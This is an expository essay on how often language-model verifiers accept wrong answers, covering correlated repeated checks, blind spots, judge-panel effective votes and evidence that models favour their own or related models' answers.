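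In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a study can make a test look too good if it includes too narrow a range of sick or healthy patients. They thought that attention to this and related biases might have prevented the early enthusiasm and later disappointment over two tests, including one that doctors had hoped would reveal cancer by measuring carcinoembryonic antigen in the blood. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* uses simulations to illustrate how sensitivity and specificity can change with the population.

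The narrow range often comes from how researchers recruit. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching chapter, explains that studies that select sick and healthy people separately tend to choose clear-cut cases. Someone who tests a verifier on deliberately spoiled answers may also be choosing clear-cut cases. If the spoiled answers are easier to spot than a real generator's mistakes, the test will understate *f*.

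The medical cases support the claim that an error rate depends on the population being tested. They can't show that a shared origin raises the error rate, because a blood test and a tumour have no training data in common. To test that, researchers need to compare verifiers on errors from their own and other model families. Lu and colleagues report that verifiers accept more errors from their own family.

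### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain on the pair from the start, as precision minus base accuracy. Substituting the formula for precision and rearranging gives:

gain = *p*(1 − *p*)*J* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The denominator is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, so gain has the same sign as the discrimination *J*. In the algebra and counting example, the gain is 10.0 percentage points for the generator that errs equally on both types, 5.2 for the one that errs mostly on counting and 15.4 for the one that errs mostly on algebra.

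Gain is the right number for choosing a verifier for a particular generator, because it measures what the user wants. But it is a poor test of whether *f* is a property of the pair, because gain, like precision, changes with the generator's base accuracy even when *s* and *f* are fixed. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.4, the gain is 19.2 points at a base accuracy of 50%, 10.0 points at 80% and 1.1 points at 98%. Comparing the two views therefore requires looking at *f* itself.

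### How large is the covariance term?

A defender of fixed rates can accept the formula and still reply that the second term is usually too small to matter. Its size is easier to judge in terms of the correlation *ρ* between *g* and *v* and their standard deviations:

*f* − E[*v*] = *ρ* × *σ*ᵥ × (*σ*₉ / E[*g*])

*σ*ᵥ measures how much the verifier's leniency varies between problems, and *σ*₉ does the same for the generator's error rate. All three factors have to be substantial for *f* to change much. In the example they are 1, 0.3 and 0.75, which gives the 22.5 points. If the verifier accepted 35% of wrong algebra answers and 45% of wrong counting answers, *σ*ᵥ would be only 0.05. The generator that errs mostly on counting would then have *f* = 43.75%, and its precision would be 89.2% instead of 90%, a difference most engineers would consider too small to justify a new measurement.

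Some verifiers probably have a small *σ*ᵥ. Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a pair of components in which one is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that engineers can plausibly claim it has no faults. If a verifier like this really is perfect, *v*(*x*) is zero everywhere, and the covariance is zero for every generator. *σ*ᵥ is probably much larger for a language model that judges answers from memory.

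The generator's errors may also keep the same distribution while their number changes. Popov and Strigini give the example of engineers who expose a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in use, to test how well it handles the resulting faults. If the mix of radiation is the same and the faults don't come so fast that they overlap, there are more faults but the same share of each type, so the measured coverage should also hold in use. Popov and Strigini accept that methods which are wrong in theory can be accurate enough in practice, but they want experimental evidence of where this is true.

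Checking can still help when errors are dependent. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of Knight and Leveson's programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups of three did worse than some single programs. A less correlated verifier can also be the worse choice. If the verifier in the example has *f* = 62.5% with a counting-prone generator, replacing it with one whose errors are unrelated to the generator's but which accepts 65% of all wrong answers raises *f* slightly.

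The reply is weakest for strong generators, because their few errors tend to be on hard problems. Suppose a generator makes no algebra mistakes and gets 4% of counting problems wrong. Its *f* is 70%, since every error is of the type the verifier handles badly. With only 2% of answers wrong before checking, precision is still 98.4%. But a user who assumed *f* = 40% would expect 0.9% of accepted answers to be wrong, when the true share is 1.6%. The difference could matter a lot in a loop that handles many answers, or expensive ones.

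A verifier's error rate can also differ between generators when the covariance is small. In the mathematics test by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted far more of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers than of Llama-3.1-8B's on the same problems. If the difference came from the kinds of mistakes the generators made on those problems, *v*(*x*) itself changed with the generator. Replacing E[*v*] with a single published number would then be wrong even if the covariance were zero. The size of the difference suggests that the formula loses a lot by ignoring which wrong answer the verifier is judging.

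## The case that the rate belongs to the individual output

The covariance formula gives every wrong answer to a problem the same chance of acceptance. Han instead gives each wrong output its own acceptance probability, *a*. If a loop returns an answer only after several acceptances, precision depends on the whole distribution of *a*, so two generator-verifier pairs with the same mean, *f*, can have very different precision.

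### Why surviving errors are harder to catch

Suppose for now that the verifier never rejects a correct output (*s* = 1). The generator from the earlier example produces 400 wrong outputs, of which 300 are plain slips with *a* = 0.1 and 100 are subtle mistakes with *a* = 0.9. The first check passes 30 slips and 90 subtle mistakes, so *f* = 0.3. Subtle mistakes were a quarter of the errors before the check and are three quarters of them afterwards. The second check therefore passes 3 slips and 81 subtle mistakes, or 70% of the errors it sees, although the verifier hasn't changed. A third check passes 87% of the errors that remain. This leaves about 73 errors after three checks, compared with about 11 if all 400 had *a* = 0.3.

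In general, a wrong output passes *k* checks with probability *a*ᵏ, as long as the verdicts on that particular output are independent draws. Let *m*ₖ be the mean of *a*ᵏ over the generator's wrong outputs. Every correct output passes, so:

precision after *k* checks = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*ₖ)

With one check, *m*₁ = *f* and this is the usual formula for precision. With two, *m*₂ = *f*² + Var(*a*), which has the same extra variance term as Eckhardt and Lee's formula for two programs that fail together. The share of errors surviving *k* checks that also pass the next one is *m*ₖ₊₁/*m*ₖ. Han proves that this share rises with every check unless all wrong outputs have the same *a*. Each check therefore multiplies the odds of correctness by less than the one before. The Odds Law applies the first multiplier to every check, so it is correct for one check but overestimates the odds for more than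 one.

### A worked case

To quantify this, Han assumes that *a* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two positive parameters, *α* and *β*, and mean *α*/(*α* + *β*). A large *β* means few errors have an acceptance probability close to 1.

The parameters also determine how strongly two verdicts on the same wrong output are correlated. Both verdicts are acceptances with probability *m*₂, compared with *f*² if they were independent, so their covariance is *m*₂ − *f*² = Var(*a*). Dividing by the variance of a single verdict, *f*(1 − *f*), gives the correlation *c*:

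*c* = Var(*a*) / (*f*(1 − *f*)) = 1/(*α* + *β* + 1)

At *c* = 0, every wrong output has the same *a*, and the Odds Law holds. At *c* = 1, every *a* is either 0 or 1, so repeating the check doesn't help.

After a wrong output has passed *j* checks, its chance of passing another is (*α* + *j*)/(*α* + *β* + *j*), and multiplying the first *k* of these chances gives *m*ₖ. In Han's example, half of the outputs are correct, *f* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.3, so *α* = 0.7 and *β* is about 1.63. For 1,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong:

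| Check | Surviving errors that pass it | Wrong outputs left | Precision | Precision if verdicts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 150 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 76.5 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62.3% | 47.7 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74.2% | 24.5 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 9.1 | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

An engineer who assumes independence will underestimate the share of wrong answers about 20-fold after five checks and 3,000-fold after ten. She would need about 37 checks to get the precision she expected from five. With many checks, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*<sup>*β*</sup>, so doubling the number of checks here cuts it to about a third. Under independence, a single extra check would cut it slightly more.

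### Blind spots put a ceiling on precision

The Beta model still lets precision approach 100% eventually. A blind spot prevents this. If the verifier always accepts a share *B* of the wrong outputs, *m*ₖ can never fall below *B*, and precision can never exceed:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*B*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *B* = 0.1, the ceiling is 90.9%. Together, the checks can multiply the odds of correctness by at most 1/*B*, which here is ten. An acceptance probability just below 1 isn't much better in practice. Removing nine tenths of the errors with *a* = 0.97 takes 76 checks.

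An engineer cannot tell from *f* and *c* whether she has this problem. Another verifier might always accept 57 of the 500 wrong outputs and accept each of the other 443 with probability 0.21 on each check. It would also have *f* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.3, and its results would match those of the verifier in the table after one check and after two. After ten checks, however, its precision would be 89.8%, compared with 98.2% for the verifier in the table. Further checks would not help because the remaining errors would be the 57 outputs it always accepts.

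A case study of a satellite catalogue, *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026), describes a blind spot in ordinary software. Two programs computed seven counts for publication and agreed on all of them, but three were wrong, one by more than a factor of four. The programs used different languages and data structures, but both imported the same list of constants, and whoever compiled it had misread the status codes in a source catalogue. The first correction also got two codes wrong, and the new checks missed this too. Only a line-by-line reading of the source's definitions revealed the mistake. Running either program again would not have exposed these errors, since *a* was 1 for them.

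Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, reaches a similar limit with a simpler model. A group of critics shares a blind spot that contains a fraction *B* of all wrong claims. Outside it, each critic independently catches a wrong claim with probability *t*, and a single alarm is enough to have the claim repaired or rejected. If every flagged error is dealt with successfully, the share of all generated claims that are wrong and get through *n* critics is:

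(1 − *p*) × [*B* + (1 − *B*)(1 − *t*)ⁿ]

Suppose 20% of claims are wrong, *B* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.7. Three critics bring the error rate below 3%, and five bring it below 2.1%. No number of critics can bring it below 2% of all claims, or 2.4% of accepted claims if the rest are discarded. More critics also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of valid claims, five critics together flag 23% of them.

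For a loop that repairs answers, failed repairs may matter more than the blind spot. If only 80% of flagged errors are fixed, the floor after one round rises from 2% to 5.6%. Gutiérrez chose his parameter values to illustrate the theory and did not estimate them from real critics, so his work doesn't show how large *B* is for any actual system.

### When another check lowers precision

Real verifiers also reject correct outputs, and some correct outputs are more likely to be rejected than others. Unusual but valid code is one of Han's examples. If *n*ₖ is the mean probability that a correct output passes *k* checks, then:

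precision after *k* checks = *p* *n*ₖ / (*p* *n*ₖ + (1 − *p*)*m*ₖ)

Another check helps only if the surviving correct outputs are more likely to pass it than the surviving errors. At the first check this condition is *s* > *f*, but it can fail later. Han keeps the wrong outputs from the worked case and adds correct outputs whose acceptance probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 4, so *s* is about 0.67. At the fifth check, 75.0% of the surviving correct outputs pass and 74.2% of the surviving errors do. At the sixth, the figures are 76.5% and 77.7%, so the check slightly lowers precision. Precision peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty, whereas the Odds Law, using the same *s* and *f*, predicts near-certainty.

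What happens in the long run depends on which group has more outputs that are almost certain to pass. Let *β* describe the wrong outputs, as before, and *β*′ the correct ones. Han proves that there are three regimes:

- If *β* is greater than *β*′, near-certain acceptance is rarer among errors than among correct outputs, and precision eventually rises towards 100%.
- If the two are equal, precision levels off below 100%.
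- If *β* is less than *β*′, enough checks will drive precision towards zero, even if *s* is well above *f*.

In the example, *β* is 1.63 and *β*′ is 4, which puts it in the last group.

A blind spot can produce the same decline when every correct output has the same chance of acceptance. If the verifier with 57 undetectable errors accepts each correct output with probability 0.9 on each check, precision is 75.0% after one check and peaks at 85.6% after three. It falls back to 75.4% by the tenth check because all 57 errors remain, while only 174 of the 500 correct outputs are left.

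Han argues that false rejections only add attempts and don't reduce precision if the loop generates a fresh answer after each rejection. This seems mistaken, because a wrong answer may replace the rejected correct one and pass. Repeated checking can therefore make results worse in a retry loop too.

Uneven rejection doesn't always cause a decline. Most of the false rejections that Yin and colleagues recorded came from programs that rejected every case of their task. If the programs are deterministic, a correct solution that passes once will pass every time, so rerunning the programs rejects no additional correct solutions and leaves precision unchanged.

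### How many checks are worth buying

Checks cost money and time, so an engineer should usually stop well before precision peaks or levels off. Han's rule is to maximise the value of a correct answer times the precision, minus the cost of the checks. The engineer buys another check if the expected gain in precision, times that value, is more than the check costs. The right number can be worked out for the verifiers above, assuming again that *s* = 1 and *p* = 0.5:

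| How the errors behave (*f* = 0.3 in each case) | Best number of checks if a correct answer is worth 100 checks | If it is worth 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verdicts | 4 | 6 |
| Beta distribution, *c* = 0.3 | 6 | 15 |
| 57 of 500 errors always pass, *c* = 0.3 | 3 | 5 |

Correlated verdicts can justify either more checks or fewer. In the Beta model, each check removes less error than it would under independence, but more error remains, so more checks are worthwhile. Making the answer ten times as valuable multiplies the best number of checks by about 2.5, whereas under independence it adds only two checks. If the verifier has a blind spot, checking soon removes the errors it can catch, and the money is then better spent on something else. Han recommends a verifier whose errors are less related to the generator's, such as one from another model family or one that uses tools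 or external evidence.

An engineer who knows only *f* and *c* can't choose between 5 and 15 checks in the last column. This is a problem for Han's proposal to use *c*, which takes only two verdicts per output to estimate, as the main guide to whether more checks are worthwhile. A high *c* is a good reason to doubt the Odds Law, but it isn't enough to determine how many checks to run.

### Do real verdicts behave like this?

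All of Han's evidence is synthetic. In his main test, he simulated 4,000 wrong outputs, fitted the Beta model to eight verdicts on each and predicted a precision of 95.4% after five checks, compared with a true value of 95.3%. But he drew the simulated acceptance probabilities from a Beta distribution, so the test shows only that his method can recover this pattern when it exists, not whether real verifiers show it.

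Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, provide some of the missing data. They asked seven open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, to judge 250 responses to reasoning questions, ten times each under three prompts. They used human labels as the oracle. On the 150 responses in the easier set, the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same response ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. They calculated this correlation within the correct and the wrong responses, so the difference between those groups doesn't inflate it.

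These correlations are much higher than the 0.3 in Han's example. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, had a correlation of 0.72 under the benchmark's standard prompt. With *c* = 0.72, *f* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5, the Beta model would give a precision of 77% after one check, 84% after five and 87% after ten, so repetition would lose most of its benefit. The exact figures may not carry over to a verifier in a loop, because two of the three prompts gave the model a reference answer, which such a verifier wouldn't have.

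Zhang and Martinez also tested the Beta model by using it to estimate each verifier's *f* without the human labels. For comparison, a model that treated the verdicts as independent gave 95% intervals that excluded the human-labelled value in all 42 settings. The Beta model's intervals contained that value in 31 of the 35 settings in which the verifier accepted correct responses more often than wrong ones. They excluded it in the other seven, where *J* was zero or negative, because the fitting method assumes that *J* is positive. These results are clear evidence against independence but only mild support for the Beta distribution. The Beta model's intervals for *f* on the easier set averaged 53 percentage points wide, and intervals that wide are likely to contain the human-labelled value even if the distribution is wrong.

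The verifiers also did not identify their own unreliable verdicts very well. When a prompt asked the verifier to rate difficulty, accounting for that rating removed at most 35% of the excess variation between responses, and less than 15% for four of the six models for which the comparison was possible.

### Nine judges and two votes

Engineers often use several models instead of asking one model repeatedly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much this helps, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose.

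On average, the correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where *N* is the number of judges and *c* is now the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*c*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more similar judges can't raise the result above 1/*c*, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

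All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, which are the closest thing here to a loop that requires nine acceptances. They were wrong on 9.1% of those pairs, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent. Ambiguous sentences with debatable majority labels may account for some of these errors, but they don't explain most of the result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

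The 2.2 effective votes should not be used as the number of checks in the Odds Law. Effective votes measure how much averaging reduces random variation, while a loop that accepts an output only if every check accepts it depends on *m*ₖ. In Han's worked case, ten checks are worth 2.7 votes by this formula. With 2.7 checks the Odds Law gives a precision of 96.3%, but the actual figure is 98.2%. Kohli's correlation also covers all judge errors, whereas Han's covers only verdicts on wrong outputs. Kohli's tasks were all classifications or choices between two responses, so the number may be different for checking long proofs or programs.

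Other panels give similar numbers. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed each of its members. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right on about 92% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

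### Is one number per output enough?

Han gives each wrong output a single *a* that applies to every check. This is hardly an assumption for repeated samples from one unchanged verifier, because the verifier gets the same input each time and the randomness is fresh. The verdicts are therefore independent draws with the same probability.

A model that gives each output a single acceptance probability, *a*, can fail badly when the verifiers differ. Suppose verifier A always accepts 120 of 400 wrong outputs, all with errors in units, and always rejects the rest. Verifier B does the same with a different 120, all with sign errors. Both have a false acceptance rate of *f* = 0.3. Running A twice leaves 120 errors, but running A and then B leaves none. Averaging over the two verifiers gives 240 outputs *a* = 0.5, so the model predicts that 240 × 0.5² = 60 errors will survive two checks, which is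 wrong for both procedures.

Han acknowledges that a mixed set of verifiers needs a separate acceptance probability for each pair of verifier and output, and he calls his model a first approximation. But his main practical advice is to bring in a different kind of verifier, and the approximation is weakest in that case. An engineer can use his model to see that more checks by the same verifier won't help, but not to predict how much a particular new verifier will.

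Kohli's results show that one number per item does not capture all the dependence between judges. If it did, any two judges with similar error rates would have about the same correlation. The judges' error rates were all between 28% and 36%, but the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. This hardly affected the count of effective votes, which was 2.16 instead of 2.18 under a method that allows for unequal correlations.

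It can greatly affect whether the panel is right. Hossain and colleagues took ten judges' votes on 2,000 pairs of responses and reversed the correct label on up to 20% of the pairs. They chose pairs on which the judges most swayed by the order of the responses had favoured the worse response. At 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet 21% of the decisions backed by at least three quarters of the judges were wrong.

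They created that pattern deliberately, but also found smaller groups of judges failing together in unaltered data. The majority chose the wrong response on 319 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for such judges. Removing one group of judges with correlated errors corrected 104 of these decisions. To find such a group, an engineer needs a record of which verifier accepted which wrong outputs, because neither an average *f* nor an average correlation will reveal it.

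## Do verifiers accept more errors from their own model family?

Engineers choosing a verifier rarely know which models fail on the same problems, but they know who developed each model. If verifiers accept more errors from their own family, engineers could catch some of those errors by choosing a verifier from a different developer.

Several experiments suggest that a model is unusually likely to accept its own wrong answers. It is much less certain whether a model also accepts more errors from other models in its family, as when Qwen2.5-72B checks Qwen2.5-7B, and the main direct evidence on this comes from a single study.

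### Self, sibling or stranger

That study is the one by Lu and colleagues, who evaluated 37 models on nine benchmarks. Their comparison of the three pairings uses 21 of these models, all of which had further training after the base stage. Four belong to the Llama3 family, seven to Qwen2.5, six to Qwen3 and four to DeepSeek, and they range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every model solved the problems and then judged the solutions of every model, itself included, which makes 441 pairs:

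| Pairing | Number of pairs | Generators that Llama-3.1-70B judges |
|---|---|---|
| Self | 21 | Itself |
| Same family | 96 | Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters |
| Cross-family | 324 | 17 Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models |

For each verifier, Lu and colleagues averaged *f* separately over the generators in each row, then compared these averages with the verifier's own accuracy at solving the problems. Better solvers accepted more wrong answers in self-verification and same-family verification, but slightly fewer in cross-family verification. Verifier gain was smallest in self-verification, a little larger within families and largest across them.

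Lu and colleagues plot these results without tabulating the rates, so it is hard to tell how many percentage points a shared family adds to the false acceptance rate. The differences in gain are a poor substitute for those rates because gain also depends on the generator's base accuracy. A model that gets most answers right gains little from checking itself, so it can look much more useful as a cross-family verifier even if its error rates are the same for every generator.

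The trends in *f* avoid that problem but are confounded by generator accuracy. In self-verification, a more accurate verifier is also a more accurate generator, and Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators' errors are harder to catch. The rise in *f* might therefore be unrelated to any bias models have toward their own output.

This objection is weaker for siblings, because the largest model in a family judges only smaller siblings, whose errors should be easier to catch. Yet among the DeepSeek models, *f* in same-family verification tended to rise with the verifier's size. General leniency in larger verifiers is unlikely to explain this, because *f* in cross-family verification fell slightly across all 21 models as verifiers became better solvers. This trend is the study's strongest evidence for a real family effect, but I would not put much weight on it because it covers only four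 models.

The model families in the study also overlap. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, as their full names (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen) indicate. Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek therefore share some ancestry, and 188 of the 324 cross-family pairs combine two of these three. The other 136 pair a Llama model with a non-Llama model. If common ancestry raises *f*, the 188 related pairs raise the cross-family average, and the study understates the effect of family.

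Self-verification may also add little because some models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found at least one in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The word "wait" is a crude sign of checking. But if the count is roughly right, a wrong answer from Qwen3 has often survived one check by the same model before formal verification. By Han's argument about surviving errors, *f* would then be high in self-verification even if the model had no preference for its own answers.

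### Six models judge the same wrong answers

Jin and colleagues ran a much cleaner test of self-verification. They had six vision-language models, each with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, answer questions about medical images from five datasets. They kept the 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one, using the same prompt and without naming the model that wrote it. This produced 122,364 verdicts. Since every answer was wrong, every acceptance was a false acceptance.

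A language model labelled each answer as right or wrong by comparing it with the dataset's reference answer. A human expert agreed with the label in 98 of 100 sampled cases, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain a large effect.

Suppose MedGemma, a medical model from Google, accepts 80% of its own wrong answers and 60% of those from Phi-4, a Microsoft model. MedGemma's mistakes might be more convincing, in which case the other verifiers should also accept them more often than Phi-4's. MedGemma favours its own errors only if the gap between the two acceptance rates is larger when MedGemma is the verifier than when other models are.

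Jin and colleagues made this comparison for all six models at once with a mixed-effects logistic regression. It treats the log odds of acceptance as a sum of terms for the verifier's general leniency, how readily verifiers accept the generator's errors, and the dataset. Each verifier also has a term that applies only when it judges its own answer. The "mixed effects" are further adjustments for individual questions and inputs, and for each verifier's leniency on each question.

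A model that gets a question wrong may know little about the subject and accept almost any wrong answer to it. Unlike the covariance formula, the regression can largely separate this from the tendency to accept the specific wrong answer that the model itself gave, because it adjusts for verifier and question together.

All six models accepted their own errors more often than the other terms predict. The effect is given as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a verifier accepts its own wrong answer divided by the odds that it accepts a comparable one from another model. The ratio is largest for MedGemma, at 8.53 (95% interval 7.37 to 9.87), and smallest for Lingshu, at 2.32 (2.06 to 2.62).

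An odds ratio becomes a percentage only with a baseline. If MedGemma accepts 50% of comparable errors from other models, its odds of acceptance are 1. For its own errors they are 8.53, which corresponds to a probability of 8.53/9.53, or 89.5%. The third column of the table applies the same assumed baseline of 50% to each verifier. The last two columns come from a smaller experiment by Jin and colleagues, which included correct answers as well:

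| Verifier | Odds ratio | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 50% of others' | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance of own correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 89.5% | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 84.3% | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 81.3% | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 76.0% | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 70.3% | 5.8 | 12.9 |
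| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 69.9% | 18.7 | 4.8 |

MedGemma has the largest odds ratio but only the second-smallest difference in percentage points. This can happen because the same odds ratio produces a smaller percentage-point difference when acceptance rates are near 0% or 100%. At an odds ratio of 8.53, a verifier that accepts 85% of other models' errors would accept 98% of its own, a difference of 13 points. The odds ratios also compare answers question by question under similar conditions, and averaging over easy and hard questions usually shrinks the difference. The percentage points are more useful to an engineer who wants to know how many more errors will get through, even though they come from a smaller sample.

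### A preference for correct answers too

Jin and colleagues used the smaller experiment to test whether the models favoured all their own answers or only the incorrect ones. All six models again judged each of 1,200 answers, half of which were correct.

On average, a verifier accepted its own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and its own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct ones. Self-verification therefore raised both *f* and *s*, and discrimination (*J*) was about 7 points lower (95% interval: 2 to 12 points).

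The higher *s* offsets part of the precision lost to the higher *f*. Suppose a verifier has *s* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.50 on other models' answers, and 60% of the answers are correct before checking. Its precision is 70.6%. Adding the average differences gives *s* = 0.905 and *f* = 0.676 on its own answers, and precision falls to 66.8%. If only *f* increased, precision would fall to 64.0%.

The fall in *J* is also less consistent than the six odds ratios suggest. *J* fell by 26 points for Gemma-4, and without that model the average fall is 3.3 points. *J* rose for Phi-4 and MedGemma, although their intervals are wide enough to include a fall. Each verifier judged only about 100 of its own wrong answers in this experiment. The result supports the claim that self-verification reduces discrimination on average, but it can't show that this happens with every model.

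Neither experiment measures a family effect. The regression has a term for a model judging itself but none for a model judging another model from its family. For example, MedGemma and Gemma-4 both belong to Google's Gemma line, but the regression treats them as unrelated. If models also favour answers from their own family, the comparison group includes some of those favoured answers, and the odds ratios understate the gap between a model's own answers and those of unrelated models.

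### Checks written from the problem alone

A verifier can also write a program to test an answer. Alwani and Wang compare two ways of doing this in *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*. In one, the model that solved the problem also writes the checks. In the other, a large model from a different family reads only the problem and writes a program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer.

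Suppose a problem asks how many positive divisors 12 has. The answer is six, but the solver overlooks 12 itself and says five. If the solver then writes a program to check its answer and leaves out 12 again, the program will also count five and accept the answer. A second model that has never seen the solution has to work out for itself which numbers to count. It will reject the answer if it includes 12, but it may make the same mistake.

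On MATH-500, checks by the same model had what Alwani and Wang call a false-acceptance rate of 13.8%. It rose steadily with difficulty, from 1.4% on the easiest of five levels to 30.8% on the hardest. The strict version of their cross-family method required several generated programs to agree and filtered out programs that accepted deliberately bad answers. It accepted 171 of 498 answers, all of them correct, and the 95% interval for its precision has a lower bound of 97.9%.

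If the 13.8% is a share of accepted answers (1 − precision) rather than of wrong answers (*f*), it would rise with difficulty even if the verifier's error rates stayed constant. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, for instance, 1.7% of accepted answers are wrong when the solver's base accuracy is 95%, and 25% are wrong when it is 50%. Much of the rise from 1.4% to 30.8% could then come from the solver making more mistakes on hard problems.

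The cross-family result is impressive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of family. The second model belongs to another family, but it is also large and never sees the solution. The method adds a filter, requires programs to agree, and leaves about two thirds of answers unaccepted. Any of these differences could reduce false acceptance. To isolate the effect of family, an experimenter would have to replace a model from the solver's family with an equally capable one from another family and keep everything else fixed.

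In another test, Alwani and Wang required agreement between programs written by models from Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. This panel accepted 69 of 175 answers, again without an error. Alibaba also makes Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the solvers they examined, so a mixed panel can work well without excluding models related to the solver.

MATH-500 is also an unusually favourable test, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce 54.6% of its problems word for word. On competition problems published after the solver's training, the cross-family method accepted only 3–12% of answers. All the accepted answers were correct, but even a 12% acceptance rate gives only 15 answers on a set of 125 problems, and 15 correct out of 15 is compatible with a true precision as low as 78%.

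### Do related models make the same mistakes?

If models from the same family often give the same wrong answer, one is likely to be a poor check on another. Kim and colleagues measured how often models share a wrong answer and looked for characteristics that predict this agreement. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. But large, accurate models also made highly correlated errors when their companies and architectures differed.

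This result supports a family effect only indirectly, since a verifier that reads another model's solution may notice a mistake it would have made itself. It also suggests that using a verifier from a different developer may help less than expected if both models are very capable.

*FUSE* (2026), a method for combining several verifiers without labelled answers, offers a similar hint from newer models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, and seven models scored its answers. Their scores formed two main groups of correlated verifiers:

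- Qwen2.5-72B and a critic model based on Llama-3.1-70B, which were the weaker pair.
- GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were stronger.

The stronger group contains three OpenAI models, as a family effect would predict, but it also includes DeepSeek-V3.2. The two weaker models come from different families. Ability seems to explain the groups at least as well as family does. However, accurate verifiers tend to agree because they are often right, so correlated scores do not necessarily mean correlated errors. Correlations on wrong answers alone would be needed to learn about false acceptance.

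### When another family doesn't help

A verifier from another family can be worse than the generator at choosing among the generator's solutions. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash on 86 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Each model wrote several solutions, and a verifier then selected one. Compared with letting the generator choose among its own solutions, a stronger verifier from another family raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3.

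Only one of the two outside verifiers helped, which suggests that using a different family is not enough. But on 86 problems, one verifier led to about three more correct selections and the other to about two fewer, so either difference could easily be chance. Selection also depends on how a verifier ranks several solutions, and a verifier can rank well while accepting too many wrong answers. The experiment is a reasonable warning against choosing a weak verifier for the sake of diversity, but it provides little evidence about the size of *f*.

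*SIEVE*, by Doguk Kim, reports a more severe failure. Gemini 3 Flash Preview checked answers from six smaller models in the Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 families, and it accepted up to 89.5% of the incorrect answers from a Gemma model. Without the corresponding rate for Qwen answers, it is impossible to tell whether Gemini accepts more errors from Gemma, which Google also makes. The figure is also a maximum, and it may rest on a small number of answers because capable models make few errors on school mathematics problems, one of the two tasks in the experiment.

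A family effect could still exist alongside much larger differences in ability, but these results show why "use a model from another developer" is incomplete advice. If the new verifier is weaker, its higher general error rate can outweigh any benefit from switching families.

### How large is the effect beside other differences?

The best estimate for self-verification is the average of about 18 percentage points from Jin and colleagues. That is a substantial increase in *f*, but other changes can matter as much or more:

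| What changes | Difference in *f* (percentage points) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier judges its own errors instead of other models' | 6 to 36, average 18 | Jin and colleagues |
| Models check themselves on medical images instead of general ones | 22 to 34 | Jin and colleagues |
| The same model follows a different checking procedure | 33 | Jin and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B judges Qwen3-32B instead of Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | Zhou and colleagues |
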